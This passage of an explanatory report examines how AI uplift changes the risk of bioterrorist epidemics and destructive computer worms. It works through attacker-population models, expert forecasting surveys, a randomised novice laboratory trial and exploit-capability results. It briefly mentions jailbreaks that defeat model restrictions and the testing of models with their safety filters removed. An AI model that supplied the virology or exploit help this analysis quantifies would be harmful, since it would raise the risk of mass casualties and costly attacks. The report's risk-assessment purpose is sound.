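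Righetti also considered a system that could help identify more dangerous viruses. This raises the annual probability only slightly further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year, mostly because he assumes each epidemic would kill four times as many people.

### How the attackers change

Righetti's point values, unlike his totals, show which group the risk comes from, but one row of his summary table needs correcting first. He labels the row as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", and enters 67% for PhDs and 33% for the other two groups. If that label were right, PhDs would fail twice as often as everyone else, and about 278,000 people could carry out an attack today. If the row instead gives the share who get through, the total is 152,000, which is closer to the 89,000 in his simulation. He also labels almost the same figures as a success rate in a more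 detailed table, so the calculations below treat the row as the share who get through.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | 220 million |
| Able to carry out an attack, before | 20,000 | 66,000 | 66,000 | 152,000 |
| Able to carry out an attack, after | 40,000 | 726,000 | 660,000 | 1.43 million |
| Willing each year, per million able people, before | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.057 |
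| Willing each year, per million able people, after | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.048 |
| Expected attempts per 1,000 years, before | 6 | 2 | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| Expected attempts per 1,000 years, after | 12 | 44 | 13 | 69 |

("Before" and "after" refer to the capability, and the attempts are those by people able to carry them out.)

Before the capability exists, PhDs account for about 70% of expected attempts. Afterwards, their expected attempts double, but their share falls to about 18%, and science graduates account for about 63%. Using 26% instead of 33% for the two less skilled groups changes these shares by only a few percentage points.

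A single conditional probability of misuse can't be used for both the people who are able before the capability exists and those who are able afterwards. Before the capability exists, an average of 0.057 in every million able people are willing in a given year. Afterwards the average falls to 0.048, even though willingness has doubled in two groups and stayed the same in the third, because most of the newly able people come from groups that were less willing to begin with. Brown and Cox's table of elite and ordinary attackers shows the same kind of reversal.

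Suppose an assessor believes that the capability leaves everyone's willingness unchanged. With a 20% chance that each attack becomes an epidemic, calculating each group separately gives an annual risk of 0.8%. Keeping the old average of 0.057 and multiplying it by the new total of 1.43 million able people gives about 1.6%, double the correct figure. An assessor who studies only today's most likely attackers would instead underestimate the risk, because those attackers are mainly PhDs, and the risk from PhDs alone rises only from 0.12% to 0.24%.

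An assessor needs something like Righetti's table to find the right misuse factor, because that factor depends on which people gain the ability and how willing they are to misuse it.

People also differ within each group. Righetti left the success rate against practical obstacles unchanged, even though his scenario includes AI help with planning. The few graduates who could succeed in the laboratory today are exceptional and would probably handle the other obstacles well too. Those who succeed only with AI would be more ordinary. He assumed that their lower average ability would roughly cancel out the benefit of better plans, but he had no data to support this.

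#### Point values and medians

If the chance of an epidemic is 20%, the attempts in the table imply an annual risk of 0.17% before the capability appears and 1.4% after. Righetti's simulated medians are 0.15% and about 1.0%. His medians differ from these figures because many of his inputs have distributions with a long tail of high values.

Suppose the share of graduates who could make the virus is equally likely to be 0.1%, 0.5% or 2.4%. The average is 1%, but the median is 0.5%, so multiplying by the average gives a result twice as high as multiplying by the median. Righetti estimates this share at 1%, with a range of 0.1% to 4%. A lognormal (a typical skewed distribution) with that range has a median of about 0.6%. Several of his point values are above the medians implied by their ranges, and multiplying them compounds the gaps. The medians for the three groups also do not add up to the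 median of the total.

Skew affects the death tolls even more. Righetti calls 2,000 a year the expected deaths without the capability, but that figure is the median of his simulations. Expected deaths are an average, which a few very deadly simulated outcomes pull above the median. Fitting a lognormal distribution to his range of 146 to 35,000 deaths gives an average of about 9,000. A government comparing this risk with the cost of preventing it would normally want the average.

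### Willingness

Righetti doubled willingness among graduates and others because people may be more likely to try something if they know AI has made it easier. Someone who would probably not start a project they expected to take a year and have a 1% chance of success might start if it took three months and had a 20% chance. The National Research Council criticised the 2006 bioterrorism assessment for treating terrorists' choices as if they did not respond to what an attack could achieve, and Righetti's model allows for at least one such response.

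The effect of greater willingness depends heavily on whether the capability exists. Using the point values, without the capability, doubling willingness in the two groups would raise the annual risk only from 0.17% to 0.23%. The capability alone would raise it to 0.8%. Both changes together would raise it to 1.4%, because the doubling would then apply to more than ten times as many people.

Righetti's simulations show the same pattern among science graduates. Annual deaths stay below 10,000 if the graduates' laboratory success rate alone rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if their willingness alone rises to 1 in a million. If both rise to those levels, annual deaths exceed 100,000.

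He gives a reason for an increase in willingness, but no evidence that it would double rather than rise by a tenth or tenfold. The level before any increase is also very uncertain. His sources for it disagree by a factor of 100 or more:

- A database of terrorist incidents lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents (not counting toxins) over about 30 years. If half had a degree, the rate among 21 million graduates is about 0.01 per million a year.
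- The 32 plots against US presidents supply a comparison with another rare form of violence. In the main text, Righetti converts them to about 0.1 per million a year, but this appears to be a mistake. Spread over nearly 80 years and an average of 175 million adults, they come to about 0.002 per million, which agrees with the 1 in 400 million in his own appendix.
- In the survey, the median answer for non-experts was 1 in 10 million, or 0.1 per million. Righetti thought that some of the answers were absurdly high and treated the survey as an upper limit.
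- After combining past incidents with estimates of how many people hold extreme beliefs and act on them, he concludes in the appendix that the rate for an average person is 1 in a billion, or 0.001 per million.

The model uses a willingness rate of 0.03 per million for graduates, 30 times the appendix's final figure. If both less skilled groups start at 0.001 per million, and willingness still doubles, the capability raises the annual risk from 0.12% to only 0.3%, and PhDs still account for about 80% of expected attempts. If both start at the survey's 0.1 per million, the risk rises from 0.4% to nearly 6%. The finding that science graduates would become the main danger therefore depends on their assumed willingness, the least certain number in the model.

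Better records would help only to a point. Police may not publicise the plots they stop, and plots that are abandoned may never come to light. Public sources list about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use it. Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, so the average of past decades may be a poor guide to the next one.

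The reviewers disagreed even about which groups are more willing to turn to terrorism. Four argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to do so, for example because they tend to be better off, and two argued that they are more likely.

The absence of such an epidemic so far cannot settle the matter either. If the annual risk had been 0.15% for the past 50 years, the chance of seeing none would be 93%. If it had been ten times higher, the chance would still be 47%. Researchers can test laboratory success in a trial, and they can test screening and security by trying to get past them, but they have no equivalent experiment for willingness. Righetti thinks government agencies with secret intelligence may be able to narrow the range, but he does not expect outside researchers to narrow it much.

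### The sceptical case

Many experts doubt that AI systems make biological attacks much more likely. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the published evidence and concluded that it did not support this popular concern. A study of 45 participants by the policy research organisation RAND included a comparison group using only the internet, which the 2023 student exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lacked. Access to a chatbot did not significantly improve participants' attack plans. OpenAI found no statistically significant uplift among 100 participants. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not give enough detail for others to judge the result.

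Peppin and colleagues' other main argument is that information is only an early step. An attacker also needs equipment, materials and practical skill. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They found no study connecting better information to success at the later steps, and called for analysis of the whole process.

Righetti's model is an analysis of that kind, and it partly supports them. Even a tenfold improvement in graduates' laboratory success has a limited effect if willingness and the other obstacles stay the same. But the number of able people could still grow greatly, even if it is small today. His baseline includes only about 20,000 PhDs who could carry out an attack, fewer than the 30,000 that Peppin and colleagues cite. Most of the danger in his scenario comes from people outside that group.

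The lack of measured uplift is evidence about a different factor, whether AI systems have the capability Righetti defines. It suggests that the systems tested in 2023 and 2024 did not, and he does not claim otherwise. The studies were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and they tested knowledge and planning rather than laboratory work. Developers' assessments have since changed. In 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

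Peppin and colleagues' objection is stronger when applied to the inference from a trial to the outside world. Participants in the trial that Righetti describes would have a basic laboratory, $100,000 to spend, payment for success and no risk of being stopped by the police. A lone attacker would lack most of these advantages. The model accounts for this difference by including practical obstacles, but Righetti had no direct data on how many people would overcome them. A later trial of novices in a laboratory provides evidence on L, but it could not provide those data.

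## An expert survey on AI and epidemic risk

Righetti built his estimate from six separate inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked specialists for the final number directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025) reports the results of its survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 generalist forecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, then estimated it again for 13 hypothetical futures, each with a different new AI capability.

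The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Assuming some of the other capabilities raised the estimate by similar amounts. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, describes the generalist forecasters' results as similar. The fivefold rise is close to the one in Righetti's own model, but he also worked on the survey, so the two results are not fully independent.

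These figures probably include the risk of laboratory accidents as well as misuse. In a later survey, the institute counted accidents and attacks as human-caused, and an AI system that helps more people handle viruses could make both more likely.

The medians also don't show how much respondents disagreed. Later in 2025, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people nearly the same question for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference.

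The 2025 experts were more hopeful about safeguards. Their median estimate of epidemic risk was 1.25% if AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4%, removing about nine tenths of the risk added by AI, if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The safeguards also required the most capable models to stay closed, so the 0.4% would not apply if a developer released an equally capable open-weight model.

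The median expert put the risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza, and at 1.5% if models did well on a troubleshooting test. This is odd, because making the virus is much closer to causing an epidemic, while a good test score is only evidence that models could help someone make it. The gap is small and may be noise, but the experts do not seem to have distinguished much between a good score and the practical ability it is supposed to indicate.

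### Checking the figures against each other

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that the capability exists. Putting the survey's two figures into the total-risk formula seems to give:

(0.3 × 1.5%) + (0.7 × 0.3%) = 0.45% + 0.21% = 0.66%

The assessor has double-counted the chance that the capability would appear. The institute calls 0.3% a baseline, but it also labels the figure "unconditionally", so respondents should already have allowed for that chance. The calculation would be correct if 0.3% were the risk without the capability.

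The risk without the capability has to be worked out from the other numbers. If P is the chance of the capability and x is the risk without it, then:

0.3% = (P × 1.5%) + ((1 − P) × x)

| Chance of the capability | Implied risk without it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 0.17% |
| 20% | 0% |
| 30% | Impossible (below zero) |

Anyone who accepts both survey figures must therefore put the chance of the capability at 20% or less, and can put it at 20% only if they believe nobody could cause such an epidemic without it. An assessor who is confident that the chance of the capability is 30% can keep the 1.5% figure, but must then put the overall risk at 0.45% or more.

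The experts' own answers probably pass this check. They had to imagine that the models took the test in the first quarter of 2026, and most of them expected the capabilities to appear years later, so they presumably thought success that early was unlikely. The check is only approximate for a group, because the equation has to hold for each person's answers but not for the medians.

### The capability arrives early

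The troubleshooting test was the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. It measures the ability to work out what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. The median respondent thought that no AI model would match the top team until after 2030. In April 2025, SecureBio and the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched that team. Models could probably also give strong answers to long questions about biological threats, a second capability from the survey.

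The experts had given their forecasts only months before. According to an article on Wish Pittsburgh, they did not know that SecureBio was already testing AI systems for this ability. Part of their mistake may therefore have been misjudging how good existing models were, and they could still have been right about the pace of progress. Forecasters were also wrong about when AI systems would be able to exploit software flaws, which matters for estimating the risk from computer worms.

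Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions of the test they took, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists. But not every reported score covers the full test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the 107 questions without images, out of 279 in the full version, and cautions that its result does not describe performance on the whole test. Before using the survey's 1.5%, an assessor has to check that a model has met the survey's condition and not an easier one.

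Once the condition is met, the capability factor is 1. If the test result is all an assessor has learned, and she had believed the 1.5%, the rules of probability require her to adopt it as the current risk. In practice, she will also have learned when the model passed, what else it can do and how much it helps people in a laboratory. She may reasonably end up with a different figure, but she could also use this reasoning to dismiss every passed test as less important than it had seemed beforehand.

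### Cause and evidence

An estimate of risk "given the capability" reflects both the harm the capability would cause and what else would likely be true if it arrived. An expert in early 2025 who imagined a model matching top virologists within a year was also imagining fast AI progress. In that scenario, models would probably have many other new abilities by 2028, and governments would have had less time to prepare. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both optimists and pessimists cited this lack of time as a reason faster progress raises risk.

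This invented example gives the same two figures as the survey. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, AI progress is slow in 900 and fast in 100. No model passes the test in the slow futures, and a model passes in half of the fast futures.

| | Slow progress | Fast progress, test not passed | Fast progress, test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of futures | 900 | 50 | 50 |
| Risk of an epidemic in 2028 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.5% |

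The average risk is 0.3% across all 1,000 futures, 1.5% in those where a model passes, and about 0.24% in those where none does. The gap between the last two is nearly 1.3 percentage points. But among the fast futures alone, the capability adds just 0.6 points. The rest of the gap comes from fast progress, which would still add that risk even if the developer removed the model's knowledge of virology.

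Statisticians would call the 1.5% an evidential estimate because it treats the capability as evidence about the rest of the world. The 0.6 points are a causal estimate of how much the risk would change if someone added or removed the capability and nothing else were altered. A developer deciding whether to withhold the capability needs the causal figure, which the survey did not collect.

The same problem affects the estimate for safeguards. If major economies have passed laws on DNA orders, they have probably taken other precautions against epidemics too. Some of the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% may reflect those precautions, in which case the laws and the protection against jailbreaks would lower the risk by less than that on their own.

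### A laboratory trial with novices

The test result showed that models could answer hard questions about experiments, but not whether a beginner could use those answers to do the experiments. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience.

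Half the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus.

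Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds.

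The results for individual steps were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they registered in advance. Even so, it makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely.

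Righetti's model assumes a capability that raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus by 10 percentage points. The trial does not quite rule out an increase that large, because the 95% range for the main comparison extends to 2.62 times. That would raise 6.6% to about 17%, a gain of nearly 11 points. But participants did each step separately with materials the researchers supplied, which is easier than what Righetti's threshold requires.

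### Why the test and the trial disagree

Experts wrote the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test in technical language. Hong and colleagues point out that a trained virologist can ask a model a precise question and notice a bad answer, while a beginner may be unable to do either. Hindustan Times reports that novices who took the virology test with AI help scored 28%, about half of what the latest models scored alone. The novices may have used older models, but the gap suggests that much of a model's ability can be lost when a novice uses it, even before any lab work begins.

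Some skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show how to handle equipment. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. But people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so encouraging more use might not have helped.

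SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models were also frequently wrong, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. This matters for forecasting because developers can correct wrong answers by improving their models. If the main obstacle were manual skill, better answers would help much less.

Righetti writes in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that developers could use written test scores to help rule out danger while models did worse than experts. Models now do better than experts on most of these tests, but a high score cannot show that danger is present. Righetti, who also helped run the trial, thinks it suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from the test scores alone. But he warns that the trial may underestimate what models can do for people who have months to learn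 how to use them, or who have software built to make them more useful.

### Predicting the trial

Parry and colleagues asked their 77 respondents (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) to predict the results before they were known.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
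| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Respondents expected AI to more than double the success rate. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, but the groups were small and the differences between them could be partly due to chance.

This error is in the opposite direction from the one in the 2025 survey. People expected models to match top virologists on a test at least five years later than they did, but expected the models of 2025 to help novices more than those models did. The direction of the error depends on whether "capability exists" means passing a test or helping novices in a laboratory, which is another reason to use the same definition for both factors.

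Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, having seen the trial results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial results most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

These changes are small for such a surprising result. Respondents lowered their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus by much more than their estimates of epidemic risk. That is reasonable if much of the risk comes from trained people or from accidents, neither of which the trial studied. Their risk estimates also moved closer together, though this may only be because they had seen one another's answers.

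### Whether to keep the 1.5%

The first round of this later survey also provides a rough check on how people's forecasts respond when a condition comes true. It took place months after o3 had matched the top virologists, but before respondents had seen the results of the trial. If they had accepted the 2025 experts' reasoning, their median for 2028 should have been near 1.5%, but it was 0.3%, the same as before. The group as a whole did not treat the test result as a fivefold increase in risk. This does not show that anyone changed their mind, because the two surveys had different samples and some respondents may not have known about o3.

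An assessor can revise the 1.5% openly by separating the test from the practical help it was meant to indicate. As an invented example, suppose she originally thought that a model which passed would have an 80% chance of giving novices substantial help. She put the risk at 1.8% if it did and 0.3% if it didn't:

(0.8 × 1.8%) + (0.2 × 0.3%) = 1.5%

If the trial leads her to lower the 80% to 20%, the same calculation gives 0.6%. She has changed only that estimate, because of evidence about it, and other people can dispute the change. Her views on how dangerous epidemics are and whether the test counts stay the same. She should not lower the estimate to zero, because the trial used models from mid-2025 and the forecast is for 2028.

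The size of the revision is still a judgement. Murray and colleagues consider it infeasible to calculate risk directly from a model's capabilities, so they ask experts to infer from test results what else the model can probably do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a 2026 workshop paper, calls checking such estimates against real outcomes a key unresolved challenge. Nobody can wait for enough large epidemics to check the estimates this way.

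One way to limit excuses afterwards is to ask people beforehand what they would conclude from a result closer to the harm. Parry and colleagues did this for a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, the median estimate of the risk in 2028 would be 0.7%. If half of novices succeeded, it would be 1.3%. So a fivefold improvement in laboratory work would slightly more than double the estimated risk, while the experts in the 2025 survey had expected a good score on a written test to multiply it by five. The smaller increase is easier to defend, because the trial measures what novices can do, and making a virus is only one step towards an epidemic.

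Respondents did not expect such results soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may again be too low, since the earlier respondents badly misjudged the test. No research group appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using written tests in between. He would do this only for models whose developers can still tighten the safeguards after release, which excludes open-weight models.

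## A model of AI-enabled computer worms

The surveys on epidemics asked only about 2028. Over a longer period, the risk also depends on when a capability arrives and how quickly people learn to defend against it. Computer worms are useful for studying both, because hackers have released many of them and software companies have responded.

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, so its author doesn't have to break into each one. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates how much more damage worms would do if AI helped more people make them. It covers only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, and counts only economic losses. It leaves out worms that change themselves after release, although Scientific American reports that researchers working in an isolated virtual environment have built an AI-powered prototype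 that can learn.

From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected very large numbers of computers. Microsoft responded with better email filters and regular patches (updates that fix software flaws), and major worms became rare. The data set that Halstead and Righetti use lists only two since 2009, North Korea's WannaCry and Russia's NotPetya, both from 2017. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

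Both worms relied on exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws. The US National Security Agency had developed these exploits in secret, and a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked them in April 2017. Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite exploits" for code that needs no action by the victim, gives the attacker extensive remote control and works on more than 10 million systems. Exploit brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for one. Because both worms appeared within about two months of the leak, Halstead and Righetti conclude that elite exploits are the main obstacle to making a destructive worm.

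The leak also suggests that attackers who have exploits still face other obstacles. Anyone could download the exploits, and some of the world's many amateur hackers probably wanted to use them destructively. Yet only states released highly destructive worms before most users had installed the patch, and even North Korea's worm contained serious errors. An AI system that only supplied exploits might therefore add less risk than the history of the two worms suggests.

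### Capability, willingness and damage

Halstead and Righetti divide possible attackers into five classes. For each class they multiply capability, the chance that its members could make such a worm within a year, by willingness. They define willingness as the chance that at least one member would release a worm if able to, whereas Righetti's bioterrorism model used the share of people who were willing. If p₁ to p₅ are the results for the five classes, then:

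P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Each bracket is the chance that one class does not attack, so multiplying the brackets gives the chance of no attack, provided the classes act independently. The expected damage is the chance of an attack times the damage from one attack. The model counts only the first major worm of the year because that attack would change what follows, either by prompting better security or by inspiring imitators.

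These are the authors' own estimates without further AI progress. The last column multiplies the three before it.

| Class of attacker | Number | Can develop elite exploits | Can do the rest | At least one willing | Chance of attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | about 1 million | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Individual professionals | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
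| Teams of ten, such as criminal groups | 100 to 1,000 | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| Capable states, such as North Korea | 10 to 50 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| Leading states | about 5 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

Together, these figures give a 4.2% chance of an attack in a year. States account for nearly all of that risk, because the people most willing to release a worm can't make one.

The damage from an attack is also very uncertain. An accidental "kill switch" stopped WannaCry after seven hours, when infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours. If that rate had continued for another 13 hours on unpatched computers, the worm would have infected more than 400 million machines, and if damage had grown in proportion, it would have reached $3.9 trillion. Halstead and Righetti reject this figure because defenders would have disconnected machines and the worm would have run short of new targets.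 Scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's, which assume that a worm reaches only a few per cent of the world's computers, imply damage of $85 billion to $193 billion. Halstead and Righetti estimate $10 billion to $150 billion for an attack today, although they lower the minimum to $1 billion when calculating results from the survey answers.

### What the capability would add

The AI scenario assumes that a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables 25% of individual professional hackers to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. It also assumes that the models are open-weight and have no safeguards. The risk model then gives added damage of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year from the first major worm.

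Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters for the model's inputs and for direct estimates of the risk. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 at 41% given the capability, 3.5 times the figure without it. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, three times the figure without it. Experts estimated that all worms in 2026 would cause $15 billion in total damage without the capability and $67 billion with it, while superforecasters estimated $10 billion and $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti find the estimates of total damage without the capability implausibly high, because past worms of this kind caused about $1 billion a year on average.

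The first wave of the survey had 21 respondents, including eight experts, and the second had 17, including four experts. The experts were people the researchers could easily reach, and some had also commented on drafts of the report. With so few experts, a single unusual answer could move their median considerably.

The groups disagreed most about teams of ten. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that any such team would be willing at 4%, the median expert at 60% and the median superforecaster at 90%. Halstead and Righetti argue that criminal groups avoid worms because worms attract too much police attention. In 2008, for example, a group built a worm called Conficker that infected about 10 million computers, then never used it for a major attack. The superforecasters' median answers imply that such a team would release a destructive worm in about 11% of years. If that had been true since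 2009, the chance of seeing none in 16 years would have been about 15%, so the record is evidence for the lower estimate but isn't conclusive.

#### Which steps AI helps with

In this model, the added risk depends heavily on whether AI also helps with the steps after the exploit. If AI raises professionals' exploit capability to 25% and changes nothing else, their chance of attacking becomes 0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85, or 1.7%, and the total rises from 4.2% to 5.8%. At $10 billion to $150 billion per attack, that adds about $0.2 billion to $2.4 billion a year in damage. If AI also does the remaining steps for them, their chance becomes 21%, the total rises to 25%, and the added damage is about $2 billion to $30 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti expect an AI system that can develop exploits to help with the other steps too, since both depend on general coding ability, but a test of exploit development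 alone would not measure how much it helps.

Another weakness of the model is that it treats everyone in a class as equally capable, so 25% means a one in four chance that all professionals can make a worm. In the AI scenario, however, a quarter of professionals can make one. If professionals decide independently, an 85% chance that at least one is willing corresponds to an average of about 1.9 willing people a year. If a quarter of those can make a worm, the average falls to 0.47, and the chance of at least one is 38%, rather than the model's 21%. Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that they should perhaps have included the number of actors as a separate parameter.

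### When the capability arrives

In the first wave (July and August 2025), respondents also forecast when AI would reach this level. The report's summary gives 2031 for the median expert and 2029 for the median superforecaster, while a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now say these dates look too late.

Halstead and Righetti changed their minds because of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic previewed in April 2026. Mythos produced working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, while an earlier Anthropic model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. These are Anthropic's own results, obtained by expert teams with large computing budgets, and none of the exploits met every part of the "elite" definition. Even so, Halstead and Righetti can't rule out that an open-weight Mythos without safeguards would meet their condition.

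They judge that the condition has not been met, because Anthropic has not released Mythos without strong safeguards. They are therefore counting access as part of the capability. An assessor who does the same would count the safeguards twice by also lowering the misuse factor because of them.

### Putting time into the formula

If the capability could arrive on any date, an assessor needs to know how much time remains afterwards for somebody to misuse it. The following formula includes both:

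P(harm by T) = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) [1 − exp(−∫ₜᵀ λ(s) ds)] dt

T is the end of the period. The function f(t) is the probability density of the capability's arrival time, so its integral from 0 to T is the chance that the capability arrives within the period. The hazard rate, λ(s), is the chance per unit of time that misuse occurs at time s, given that it has not yet occurred. Here λ(s) covers only misuse that causes the harm in question, so it already includes the harm factor.

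For a capability that arrives at time t, the inner integral adds up the hazard rate from t to T. The exponential of minus that total is the chance that no harm occurs by T, and subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that harm occurs. The outer integral averages that chance over the possible arrival dates, weighting each by how likely it is, with dates after T contributing nothing.

In an invented example, the capability is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next four years, with an 80% chance of arriving at all in that period. This makes f(t) equal to 0.2 per year. After it arrives, the hazard rate is 5% a year:

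P(harm within 4 years) = 0.2 × ∫₀⁴ [1 − exp(−0.05 × (4 − t))] dt = 7.5%

Multiplying the 80% chance that the capability appears by the 4.9% chance of misuse in one year gives 3.9%, which is too low because most possible arrival dates leave more than a year for misuse. Using the 18.1% chance of misuse over four full years gives 14.5%, which is too high because the capability will probably not exist for the whole period. If it arrives, it will have existed for two years on average by the end of the period. The right misuse factor is about 9.4%, which gives an overall risk of 7.5%.

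The risk depends on when the capability is likely to arrive, as well as on the total probability that it arrives. Suppose that probability is still 80%. The chance of harm within four years is 12.8% if all the possible arrival dates fall in the first year, but only 2.0% if they all fall in the fourth. A forecast that a capability will probably appear "by 2030" can therefore support very different estimates of the risk by 2030.

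Halstead and Righetti's survey avoids this problem by fixing the date when the capability arrives. Respondents assumed the capability existed at the start of 2026 and estimated the chance of an attack that year. The first wave asked about attackers' capability and willingness over three months, but the second extended the period to 12 months to match the annual risk the model estimates.

Their one-year figures cannot simply be extended, however. If the superforecasters' 15% applied every year, the chance of at least one $10 billion attack in four years would be 48%. The experts' 41% would give 88%. Those totals assume that people would go on using equally vulnerable software for four years after hackers gained the means to attack it. (They also include attacks that would have happened without the new capability.)

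### Defences that adapt

If the hazard rate in the four-year example starts at 5% a year when the capability arrives but halves each year afterwards, the chance of harm falls from 7.5% to about 3.7%. The capability is still just as likely to arrive, and the hazard rate on arrival is the same as before.

A falling hazard rate also changes how risk builds up. With a constant rate, harm eventually becomes almost certain if the capability remains available. If the rate halves each year, the chance of harm never exceeds about 7%, and half of that comes in the first year. An assessor of long-run risk must therefore estimate how fast defences improve as well as how dangerous the capability is when it appears.

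It is hard to say whether the rate would fall like this, because the same AI system can help attackers find flaws and write exploits faster, and help defenders find and patch them faster. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, defenders benefit, because each patch removes an opportunity for attackers. Halstead and Righetti think that automation could increase this overlap, but that attackers could reduce it by using different models or instructions.

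The slowest step is often getting people to install a patch. WannaCry used a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. In data from 2008 to 2014, it took around 100 days for half of users to install a patch, and for some programs it took more than two years to reach 90%. Halstead and Righetti think 90% of users of common software now install patches within two weeks to three months, but they have little recent data. AI may speed up installation less than it speeds up attacks. Anthropic reported that Mythos wrote a test exploit for one Windows flaw within 31 minutes of the patch becoming available.

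Over a longer period, software companies have an advantage because they can test a program with AI and fix it before releasing it. Safer versions then gradually replace old ones. Halstead and Righetti expect this benefit to begin roughly 6 to 12 months after the AI tools become available, since major operating systems get a large update about once a year. A serious attack could also push companies and governments to improve security, as the early worms did.

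They conclude that releasing more capable models would probably raise the risk from worms in the short term (two weeks to three months) unless governments or companies speed up patching. They are unsure about the longer-term effect, which depends partly on whether AI keeps finding serious flaws in software that companies have already tested with AI.

The hazard rate would probably rise and fall over time rather than decline smoothly from the start. It might be low for the first few weeks, while attackers learn to use the system and build a worm, then rise until defences catch up. It could rise again if attackers found a new approach, as terrorists did when airports installed metal detectors. The formula allows for any such pattern, but whoever uses it has to estimate the pattern.

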